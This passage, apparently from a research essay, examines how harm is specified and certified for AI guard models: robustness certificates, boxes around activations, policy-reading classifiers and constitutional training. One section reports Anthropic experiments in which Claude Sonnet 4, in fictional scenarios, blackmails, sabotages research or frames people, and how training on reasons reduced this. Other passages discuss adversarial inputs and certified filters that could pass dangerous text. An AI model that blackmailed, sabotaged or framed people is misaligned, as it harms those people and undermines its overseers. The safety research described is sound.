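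Developers of these tools have competed every year since 2020. Under the rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), a tool earns 10 points for proving a true property or finding a valid counterexample to a false one, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The right answer can still be unclear very close to a decision boundary, because many proof methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers.

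Local robustness applies each example's label to every case in the ball around that example. This assumes that all of those cases deserve the same label, which is hard to dispute for a slightly noisy photograph of a dog. But the assumption fails if the ball is too large, and the proof doesn't test it.

### When the right answer changes inside the ball

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such failures in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One classifier came with a proof that it would keep the correct label on 87 percent of the test images as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4.

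The researchers tried to turn each digit into a different one within that limit. Their program found the most similar image of another digit, after slight rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. They then asked 40 people to classify the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits.

At a limit of 0.4, people saw a different digit in 37 percent of the automatically altered images and 88 percent of the hand-edited ones. The certified classifier kept the original label for 96 percent of the automatically altered images, as its designers had intended. But it agreed with the human labels on only 63 percent of these images and 12 percent of the hand-edited ones.

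The researchers made these images to fool the classifier, so the percentages don't measure how much of each ball has the wrong label. They do show that the proof, though correct, rested on a false assumption, and that the certificate guaranteed a mistake for some images.

A smaller ball reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. At a limit of 0.3, people still saw a new digit in 21 percent of the automatically altered images and 26 percent of the hand-edited ones. Shrinking the ball also excludes more images of the same digit. For example, a digit moved slightly to the left is still the same digit, but many of its pixels may have changed from black to white.

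Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect measure of distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. If a distance always put images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, we could classify any image correctly by comparing it with one example of each digit and choosing the nearest. The same argument applies to harm. If requests of the same kind were always closer together than harmful requests were to harmless ones, one labeled example of each kind would be enough to classify every request.

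Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the problem. MNIST's images are centered and tidy, and the altered digits probably don't resemble anything in the training or test set. A classifier can therefore ignore changes that matter to people and still score extremely well on both sets.

### Distance between sentences

A ball around a sentence is harder to define. Changing one word turns "take two tablets" into "take twenty tablets", which may be lethal advice, while "Are you a robot?" and "Am I texting to a real human?" mean the same thing but share hardly any words. There is also nothing between two sentences the way a gray pixel is between a black one and a white one.

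Researchers therefore usually use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the distance between embeddings. Training is supposed to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. But most lists of numbers don't correspond to any sentence, so a certified region may contain infinitely many points and only one actual sentence.

*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) presented a software library that prepares text datasets and classifiers for verification tools. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, used the library on two filters, one that recognizes questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one that recognizes medical questions. A chatbot could pass these questions to a system with fixed answers instead of generating its own answers.

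The researchers built several kinds of region around the example questions and tried to prove that a small network classified each region correctly. They also generated thousands of rewordings of the examples, with typos, missing words and other changes, and counted how many fell inside the regions. The table gives their results for a network with no special training.

| Region | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
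|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each example | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cube ten times as wide | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around each example and some rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box around all the examples, shrunk to exclude other questions | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% |

The proofs for the tiny cubes almost always succeeded, but those cubes contained almost no sentences besides the examples, so in practice the proofs established little more than the list theorem. The proofs nearly always failed for cubes ten times as wide, which have 10³⁰ times the volume when embeddings have 30 numbers.

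The boxes around rewordings did better than the wider cubes, especially for medical questions. Training the network to resist the worst changes within these boxes and using a more precise verification tool raised the share of boxes proved to 45 percent for robot questions and 82 percent for medical ones. So the conflict between proving a region and covering new sentences depends partly on the region's shape.

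In a second set of experiments, the regions that the tool had proved contained up to 70.6 percent of the rewordings of medical questions. This is weaker evidence of coverage than it seems, because the rewordings counted may largely be those used to build the boxes. The tool had proved 73.5 percent of the boxes, about the same share, as we would expect if so. Even testing new rewordings of the examples wouldn't show whether the regions contain a medical question on a new subject.

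Casadio and colleagues also checked whether the regions contained sentences that didn't belong there. They found such sentences in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes for robot questions and in none for medical questions. One was "You a chump", which the filter was certain to treat as a question about whether the chatbot was human. These errors were rare, but the researchers looked only for rewordings of known negative examples.

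Their rewordings weren't always faithful either. Two people checked a sample of a language model's rewordings of robot questions, and one judged that only 78 percent still deserved the original label, while the other judged that only 70 percent did. A box built around a bad rewording extends the label to a sentence that no annotator would have given that label.

If the region is supposed to contain questions that need special care, wrongly including a sentence does little damage because it only makes the filter overcautious. As Casadio and colleagues point out, the same mistake is much worse if the region is supposed to contain only safe sentences. If a dangerous sentence fell inside that region, the proof would guarantee that the filter lets it through.

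Their work gave the verification competition its first text benchmark, safeNLP, in 2024. The report on the next year's competition, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), notes that researchers still hadn't agreed on standard benchmarks for text. It repeats the suggestion that small verified models could act as filters for larger systems. Tools were still competing on safeNLP in 2026.

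The filters have to be small because verification tools can't handle large models. According to Casadio and colleagues, the most capable tool could handle tens of millions of parameters, while even BERT, a modest language model from 2018, has about 110 million. To certify guard models built on language models, researchers therefore had to find a part of the model that was easier to analyze.

### A box around 10,000 toxic examples

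Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, chose the final layer. They trained three guard models, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using the AEGIS2.0 safety dataset. In each one, the language model turns a text into a list of activations x = (x₁, …, x_d). The final layer then computes a weighted sum,

z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b,

and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The conversion uses the sigmoid function, which always gives a larger score for a larger z. The model flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

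Kezins and colleagues built the region from 10,000 records labeled "harmful" in ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. They ran each record through the model and kept the activations. To get a tighter fit, they rotated the axes to follow the directions in which the activations vary most, and they rotated the weights to match so that the scores didn't change. On each axis they recorded the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value uᵢ among the examples. The region is the box containing every point that lies between lᵢ and uᵢ on all the axes.

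To prove that the model flags everything in the box, it is enough to find the point with the lowest score. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, far too many to try if d is 4,096, as it is for Llama. But each axis contributes its own term wᵢxᵢ to the sum, so we can minimize the terms one at a time. If wᵢ is positive, the term is smallest at lᵢ, and if wᵢ is negative, it is smallest at uᵢ. The lowest sum anywhere in the box is therefore

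z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b.

If the score at this worst corner is above the threshold, so is the score at every other point in the region, and the region theorem is true. If the corner's score isn't above the threshold, the corner is a counterexample. The method is exact, and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to d.

### A box in two dimensions

Suppose a guard model has only two activations, a and b, and classifies an input as harmful when 2a − b − 0.5 is positive. Annotators have marked three examples as harmful, and the model classifies all three correctly.

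| Example (a, b) | Sum |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| (3, 1) | 4.5 |
| (3, 2) | 3.5 |

The smallest box around the examples runs from 1 to 3 on the first axis and from 0 to 2 on the second. The weight on a is positive and the weight on b is negative, so the worst corner has the lowest a and the highest b. That corner is (1, 2), where the sum is 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5. The model would classify this point as harmless, so the proof fails.

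Without the example (3, 2), the box runs only from 0 to 1 on the second axis, and the worst corner is (1, 1), with a sum of 0.5. The proof now succeeds, although the model is the same and the developer has less information about harm.

Removing examples can only shrink the box, and any proof for the larger box also covers the smaller one, so a definition of harm with fewer examples is easier to satisfy. With one example left, the box is a single point, and with none left, any model satisfies the theorem. For a version-space learner, by contrast, each additional correct label can only enlarge the region of agreement, so it can guarantee more as the list grows.

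The failure at (1, 2) also doesn't show that the model has missed any harm. The point is in the region only because a box drawn around the examples includes its corners. No annotator labeled that point, and it may not correspond to any text.

A tighter shape avoids this problem but adds little. A weighted sum over the triangle with the three examples as its corners is lowest at one of those corners, so the lowest value is 1.5 and the model flags the whole triangle. In any number of dimensions, a model with this kind of final layer flags the whole of the smallest convex shape containing the examples exactly when it flags every example. The region theorem for that shape therefore needs no more checking than the list theorem. For a larger box, the model must flag more points, but those points come from the choice of shape, not from the labels.

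### Why every box failed

Kezins and colleagues tried a single box for each model and then a collection of smaller boxes around clusters of similar examples. They used two thresholds, one that gave the best balance of correct and false alarms on 200 test records from ToxiGen and one low enough to catch all 100 harmful records in that set. Every configuration failed for every model at both thresholds. They conclude that all three models have "safety holes".

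The failure of the single-box proofs followed from the list theorem. Some of the 10,000 examples scored far below both thresholds, with minimum scores of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. The single box contains every example, including the misclassified ones, so no proof could have succeeded. Scoring each example would have given the same result without a box.

It is less clear why the proofs failed for the collections of smaller boxes. The clustering method can leave out isolated examples, so a misclassified example might not be in any of the boxes. The proofs may have failed because of real examples or because of empty corners, and a whole collection fails if even one of its boxes does.

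Kezins and colleagues reasonably treat the misclassified examples as evidence that the failures aren't just a product of the shape. But an example can also be misclassified because its label is doubtful. In one of the two they print, the user's prompt is a list of sexist remarks, and the reply is a harmless comment about news articles from the Philadelphia area. Annotators would probably mark this exchange as harmful if they judged the prompt, but might not if they judged the reply. The researchers also tested models trained on AEGIS2.0 against ToxiGen, so part of the disagreement may be between the two datasets' definitions of harm.

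A successful proof could also have meant that the model flags harmless records, because a box can contain them. To see what the boxes contained, the researchers rebuilt them from 9,900 harmful examples and tested them on 100 new harmful records and 100 harmless ones. GPT-2's box contained 83 of the harmful records, but its precision was 56 percent. The researchers describe precision as the share of harmless records that the box excludes, which would leave 44 of the 100 inside. Under the usual definition, about 65 would be inside. Proving that the model flags everything in this box would therefore have proved that it flags at least 44 of the 100 harmless records.

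### How much harm the boxes contain

Llama's box had the opposite problem, containing only 23 percent of the new harmful records. The covering premise was therefore false even for more hate speech from the same dataset, and a successful proof would not have applied to the other 77 percent. Dividing the examples into clusters raised the share inside to at most 28 percent.

Kezins and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's spreading its representations of harm over a wide area. The number of dimensions could explain much of it. On any one axis, a new example has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of being higher or lower than all 9,900 examples used to build the box. That is tiny, but a point has to stay within the box on all 4,096 axes. If the axes were independent, the chance of this would be

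(1 − 2/9,901)^4,096 ≈ 0.44.

The standard small GPT-2 has 768 activations, and the same calculation gives 86 percent, close to the measured 83 percent. The rest of Llama's shortfall may come from more scattered activations. It may also come from the rotation, which fits the axes to the examples in the box and not to new ones.

More examples would widen the box and raise its coverage, but would also make the proof harder. Llama was the most accurate of the three guard models on the test records, but its box covered the smallest share of new harm. A box's coverage is therefore a poor measure of a model's quality.

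### Probabilities instead of boxes

The researchers also replaced the box with a Gaussian mixture, a combination of bell-shaped clusters fitted to the 10,000 examples. In the mixture, points near the center of a cluster are common, and points far away are rare but possible. The researchers then asked how much of the modeled harm the guard model would flag.

This is easy to calculate because the final layer adds up weighted activations, and such a sum has a bell-shaped distribution if the activations do. If cluster k has center μₖ, covariance matrix Σₖ (which describes its spread) and share πₖ of the total, the sum z for that cluster has mean w · μₖ + b and variance wᵀΣₖw. The share of modeled harm above a threshold τ is

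Σₖ πₖ [1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − w · μₖ − b) / √(wᵀΣₖw))],

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The table compares the results with the guard models' verdicts on the 200 test records.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Modeled harm flagged | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Harmful test records flagged | 86 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
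| Harmless test records flagged | 6 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Low threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Modeled harm flagged | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Harmless test records flagged | 59 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

Kezins and colleagues call these percentages probabilistic certificates. The calculation is exact for the fitted clusters, but it applies to real texts only as far as the clusters describe them. The fit looks doubtful for BERT and Llama. Llama flagged every harmful test record but only 80 percent of the modeled harm, and BERT flagged 86 percent of the records but only 55 percent of the modeled harm. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same test records. Counting how many of the 10,000 examples each model flags would be a simple check on the fit.

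For Llama, the researchers had to ignore correlations between activations because 10,000 examples are too few to estimate them reliably in 4,096 dimensions. They acknowledge that this may misrepresent how widely the harmful activations spread.

A coverage figure can mean little by itself, as with BERT's 100 percent at the low threshold. At least one of the 10,000 examples scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13, so BERT doesn't flag all the examples to which the researchers fitted the clusters. It also flags 59 of 100 harmless records at that setting. GPT-2 has 98 percent coverage but flags 83 of 100 harmless records. A guard model that flagged everything would get full coverage and satisfy the harm theorem.

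### From activations back to text

All of these results concern the final layer. Kezins and colleagues do not verify the rest of the language model, including the part that turns a text into activations. A small change to a harmful request could move its activations out of the region, and the proof does not limit how far they can move.

The researchers also can't turn a point in the region back into a text, so when a proof fails at a corner, they can't produce a request that would get past the guard model or show that one exists. Nobody can list the requests that a successful proof covers. An operator can find out whether a particular request is in the region only by running the language model on it, and the final layer could then classify the request with almost no extra computation. The certificate would be more useful as a guarantee about unseen requests, but that requires knowing which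 of them fall in the region.

Kezins and colleagues state that their method can't certify a kind of harm that is missing from the examples. Their 10,000 examples are all toxic speech, so even a perfect result would not cover requests about self-harm, private information or chemical weapons. Adding examples of these would enlarge the region or create new ones, which could only make the proof harder. A developer who reports whether the proof succeeded, but not which examples it used, can therefore improve the result by leaving harms out.

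## Adding written rules and reasons to the examples

A written rule can cover kinds of harm that are missing from the examples. The four lock-and-alarm labels don't mention chemical weapons, but the rule "don't help anyone hurt people" covers a request for a nerve agent recipe. Such a rule is all or part of an intensional definition of harm, written in ordinary language. It is too loose for a prover to use, but a language model can read it.

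Developers combine rules with labels in several ways, which differ in what goes in and what comes out.

| Procedure | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-reading classifier | A written policy and a case | A label for the case |
| Constitutional training | Written principles and unlabeled prompts | Labeled examples, and a model trained on them |
| Inferring principles | Labeled choices, sometimes with people's reasons | Written principles |

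### A classifier that reads the policy

Most guard models learn a concept of harm in training, so a developer who wants a different concept has to retrain the model. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that receive a written policy along with each text and reason about how the policy applies before labeling the text. An operator can change what counts as harmful by editing the policy.

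OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model got 46.3 percent of cases right and the smaller one 43.6 percent, compared with about 32 percent for the general models OpenAI built them from. These scores understate how accurate the models were on each individual policy. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each policy would score about 47 percent.

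On ToxicChat, the two gpt-oss-safeguard models had F1 scores of 79.3 and 79.9. Both fall between the strict-mode and loose-mode scores of Qwen3Guard's mid-sized model, which learned from labels. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, but gives no figures. This may be because the labels contain information about OpenAI's concept of harm that the policies leave out, or because the model misapplies policies that are clear enough. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models to developers who don't have enough examples to train a good classifier for each risk.

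A classifier can score well without using the policy, because most policies require the same verdict in most cases. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) has a better test for image classifiers. It pairs one image with two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only if the classifier gets both right. A classifier that ignored the policy would fail every pair. The benchmark also separates policies of the kinds used in training from policies with new definitions. An existing guard model, SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, scored 62.5 on the familiar kinds and 39.5 on the new ones. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap, because the "familiar" kinds seem to be those in the benchmark's own training data, and the new policies may be harder.

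### Rules that produce labels

In constitutional training, the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model applies them to produce training data. Anthropic introduced the method as Constitutional AI in 2022. A model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer using a principle, and revises it. Later, a model picks the answer in each pair that better follows a principle. These choices become the labels for a reward model.

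The labels therefore record how a model applied the principles, much as many WildGuardMix labels record GPT-4's judgment. The developer can produce as many labels as she can pay for, including labels for rare kinds of harm. But the list is still finite, so concepts that disagree with the constitution on new cases will also fit it.

### Labels that produce rules

Inverse Constitutional AI works in the opposite direction, from people's choices between pairs of responses to written principles. A language model generates principles that could explain each choice. The method then groups similar principles and keeps those that best predict the choices in the whole dataset.

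Many principles can explain the same choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from the HelpSteer2 dataset. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response says it doesn't speak "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other says it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the second response, which was longer and more detailed, so "give more detail" would explain the choice. But the annotator's written reason was that the first response seemed snarky and dismissive.

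Bell and colleagues therefore developed Grounded Constitutional AI, which infers principles from annotators' reasons as well as their choices. They acknowledge that several constitutions may still explain the data equally well. Reasons rule out some explanations, but two annotators might give the same reason while having different ideas of what is dismissive.

The method also has trouble finding principles about rare harms. It scores each inferred principle by dividing the number of choices the principle predicts correctly by nine more than the number of relevant choices. A rule about poisons that correctly predicted all three relevant choices would score 3/12, or 0.25, while a rule about tone that correctly predicted only 300 of 500 would score 300/509, or about 0.59. Also, if a chatbot already refuses to explain how to poison someone, annotators will seldom see two responses that differ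 on this.

Words related to safety appeared in only 2.5 percent of the reasons in HelpSteer2, compared with 10.7 percent of the answers to a survey that asked people what principles AI should follow in general. To fill this gap, the researchers take half of the constitution from the survey.

Of 51 people who compared ten principles from each method, 41 personally preferred the grounded constitution. The researchers also trained a Mistral-7B model on each constitution and read the responses to 100 provocative prompts. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of responses from the model with the grounded constitution and 37 percent of responses from the other model. We can't attribute these gains to the reasons, because the grounded constitution also contained the general principles from the survey. A version with reasons but no survey principles would have separated the two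 effects.

### Principles that were absent from training

If a model has learned to apply rules, it should be able to follow one it has never seen. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to do this. With each prompt, a model received 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125. It wrote a draft, criticized it in light of the principles and revised it if necessary. The models first learned to imitate examples written mostly by GPT-4.1, and then were rewarded through reinforcement learning for good drafts and for revisions that improved on them. The group's earlier paper, *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented a method with similar steps that relied on prompting alone.

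The researchers tested the models on 16 principles held out of training. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared pairs of responses and chose the one that followed the principles better. It preferred the trained model to the original model with the same principles in its prompt in 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. It preferred the trained model to the prompted version of reflection in 66.8 to 86.9 percent.

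With professional standards from finance and medicine, which were further from the training data, the range against the original models was wider:

| Model | New principles | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the five | 82.5% | 51.5% | 63.0% |
| Highest of the five | 94.7% | 82.4% | 90.5% |

The lowest finance figure is indistinguishable from an even split. For one model, the researchers also compared their method with Constitutional AI training. When both models had the new principles in their prompts, the judge preferred the reflective model in 77 percent of comparisons on general principles, 72 percent in medicine and 59 percent in finance. This suggests that practice in applying changing principles prepares a model for new ones better than training on a fixed set does.

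Human judges mostly agreed with the judge model. They chose the new method in 85.3 percent of comparisons, and the judge model chose it in 91.3 percent. The trained models' final responses were about twice as long as those from prompted reflection, but their advantage remained when the researchers compared only shorter responses.

These results are about following principles in general, and many of the principles, such as being friendly, have little to do with harm. The 16 new principles came from the same sources as the training principles. A response can also win a comparison and still break a rule.

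On HarmBench, which does measure harm, the method made little difference. Without special instructions, the original model and the trained one each complied with 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Safety instructions in the prompt lowered this to 2.5 percent for the original model and 2.8 percent for the trained one. Deliberately harmful instructions also lowered the rates, to 3.1 percent for the original model and 1.9 percent for the trained one, so the content of the safety instructions may not explain the drop.

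### Training on reasons

A developer can also put reasons into the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared examples of good behavior with and without reasons. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. On average, the model misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

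They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI system in a similar situation didn't take the unethical option. Misbehavior fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, such as "think carefully about the role of AI" and "avoid deception." They removed these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the AI system made the same kind of choice but said more about its ethical reasons. Misbehavior fell to about 3 percent. Limiting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

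A transcript in which an assistant reads about an engineer's affair and then goes back to its work fits both "don't blackmail people" and "ignore the private emails". Adding the reason "using this information to threaten him would be wrong" makes the second rule a much poorer explanation, even though the transcript's label stays the same.

The third dataset was less like the tests. In it, a user with an ethical problem asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the fictional dilemmas, with misbehavior at about 1 percent. It also produced better results on a broader audit of the model's behavior. But when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehavior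 rose to 19 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results support training on good explanations but don't isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions and the rewriting could also have changed the advice itself, its tone, or how directly it dealt with the dilemma. A stricter experiment would take the best transcripts, delete the sentences that give reasons, and train a second model on what was left.

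The researchers also taught models the constitution without demonstrations, by training them on documents about it and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, so the models must have generalized beyond the situations described in the new material. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a finite set of failures and can't rule out others.

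*SIGMA* (2026) likewise found that training on single-turn conversations about moral dilemmas made models safer when they acted as agents over many steps. Of the written specifications it compared, a balanced one with explanations worked best. But rewarding a model only for following the specification raised its harmful behavior score on the AgentHarm test to 26.7, above the original model's. Rewards based on separate grading rubrics lowered the score to 16.1 but didn't help on the blackmail-type tests. The broad gains required both kinds of reward.

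### The regress objection

A rule such as "Do not cause serious injury" still depends on examples or on what the model already understands, even though it seems to convey more than any list of injuries could. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether a broken finger is serious. The developer might add that an injury is serious if it needs hospital treatment, but then someone has to decide whether an X-ray and a splint in an emergency room count as hospital treatment. She can define that too, but the new definition will contain more words to apply. Kripke's skeptic would raise a similar doubt about any word, but competent speakers really do disagree about whether some injuries are "serious".

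Written policies for classifiers support this. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a sample policy on activities that are dangerous for teenagers. It defines these as activities that could realistically cause injury, poisoning, burns, falls "or other serious harm", so a reader needs some idea of serious harm to apply the definition. The policy also gives examples. Someone may ask why a viral challenge to take too much Benadryl is dangerous, but may not urge a friend to try it. The guide recommends that every policy include four to six short labeled examples near the boundary. A developer who switches from labels to a policy therefore still writes a labeled set, though a much smaller one.

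The rest depends on the model's learned understanding, which is hard to inspect. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include policy language the model invented. More generally, *Self-CTRL* (2026) notes that language models often don't follow the principles they state. Its method can train a model either to state rules that better predict its behavior or to behave more consistently with the rules it states. In one experiment, the first kind of training produced rules that better predicted which requests the model would refuse, but a rule that accurately describes a model can still define harm badly.

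Judges use both rules and examples. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes a judge who starts with the rules in statutes and constitutions, then looks at how earlier courts applied them. If several rules fit the earlier decisions equally well, the judge chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle.

Caputo cites an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In the English case *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, a woman at home learned that her family had been in a car accident, and she suffered severe shock when she saw them in the hospital. Courts had already awarded damages to people who saw such an accident or came upon it right afterward. Those decisions fit both a rule of compensating people who were at the scene, which would exclude her, and a rule of compensating people whose shock was foreseeable, which would include her. The House of Lords decided in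 her favor in 1982, but the earlier cases alone didn't require it to.

Caputo likens Constitutional AI to Dworkin's view that judges interpret the law through principles, and likens methods that compare new requests with decided ones to Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy. The parallel explains why a constitution and a list of cases work better together than either does alone. It is weaker after a decision is made, because a judge's reasons guide and sometimes bind later judges. When a classifier that reads a policy explains its verdict on a broken finger, the explanation doesn't affect the next case unless someone adds it to the policy.

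### What a vague rule still excludes

The regress objection shows that a rule in ordinary language won't settle every case, but it can still be useful. Among the eight acts described by likely injury, lack of consent and deliberateness, the four labels left 16 consistent concepts. Suppose the developer adds the rule "an act is harmful only if it is likely to injure someone". The dancer's brush against her partner and the secret reading of the diary must then be harmless, and four concepts remain. If she also adds "deliberately injuring someone who hasn't consented is always harmful", the mugger's attack must be harmful, which leaves two concepts that differ only in whether the boxer's act is harmful.

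The same reasoning works for a vague rule. Let A be the cases to which the rule clearly applies, and let r(x) be its verdict on each of them. Adding the rule to the labels reduces the version space V to

V_r = {c ∈ V : c(x) = r(x) for every x in A}.

For the rule "do not cause serious injury", A includes breaking someone's spine but not breaking a finger. The rule works like a label for every case in A, and people can still disagree about fingers without putting the label for spines in doubt. Because A may contain unlimited cases, one sentence can rule out concepts that no finite list of labels could.

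But a rule may also exclude the right concept. The rule "harmful only if it is likely to injure someone" classifies secretly reading a roommate's diary as harmless, though many people would disagree. No label contradicted the rule, because nobody had labeled that case. A written rule is therefore an assumption about harm, just like the monotone assumption.

The calculation also describes the developer's definition, which may differ from what her model has learned. Even if everyone agrees on A, a classifier may misjudge cases in it. Tests such as the paired policies in *PolicyShiftGuard* can estimate how often that happens, but only for policies and cases like those in the test.

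### The claim that complete specification is impossible

Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that neither rules nor learned preferences can ever specify harm completely. The argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all cases are harmful, the uncertainty about the correct label for a random case, called its entropy, is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing a specification reduces this uncertainty by an amount called the mutual information between the specification and the correct label.

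Write O for the correct label, I for the information in the specification and H for entropy. Young's theorem applies to any specification when harm is external to it, and its conclusion is that

I(O; I) < H(O).

The specification always leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful. In the proof, O contains information that is not in I because harm is external to the specification. A perfect specification would determine O completely and leave no such information, so no perfect specification exists.

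By definition, I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I), where H(O | I) is the uncertainty about O that remains once the specification is known. The theorem therefore amounts to H(O | I) > 0, which means that O contains information that is not in I. If this is what Young means by "external", the conclusion is already in the assumption, and the information theory adds nothing.

"External" could also mean only that something other than the specification determines what is harmful, as on the evidential reading of a labeled set. This assumption is much more plausible, but the theorem doesn't follow from it. For example, a government, rather than a calendar app, decides which days are public holidays, but the app can still list every holiday correctly, in which case I(O; I) = H(O). Young would need a further argument to show that harm differs from holidays in this respect.

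One candidate is what Young calls semantic entropy, a measure of how widely people differ in what they mean by a word. "Harm" might mean physical injury to one person and include emotional distress or financial loss for another. Annotators' disagreements suggest that this variation is real. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with a concept that has any semantic entropy. To support this, Young infers "I(O; I) is less than H(O)" from "H(O) is greater than zero". The holiday app is a counterexample to this inference, since the label for a random day is uncertain until someone checks the app, which then removes all of the uncertainty.

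If people mean different things by "harm", there may also be no single O for a specification to match. A developer could stipulate a meaning, for example one that counts financial loss but not hurt feelings. If its terms were precise enough to settle every case, her specification would be complete by her own definition, and harm in that sense would no longer be external to the specification. People who care about hurt feelings could still object that she had defined the wrong thing.

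Young proposes I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of a system's alignment, where higher is better. But mutual information measures only how well one label predicts another, not whether they match. A guard model that labeled every harmful request harmless and every harmless request harmful would have a perfect ratio of 1.
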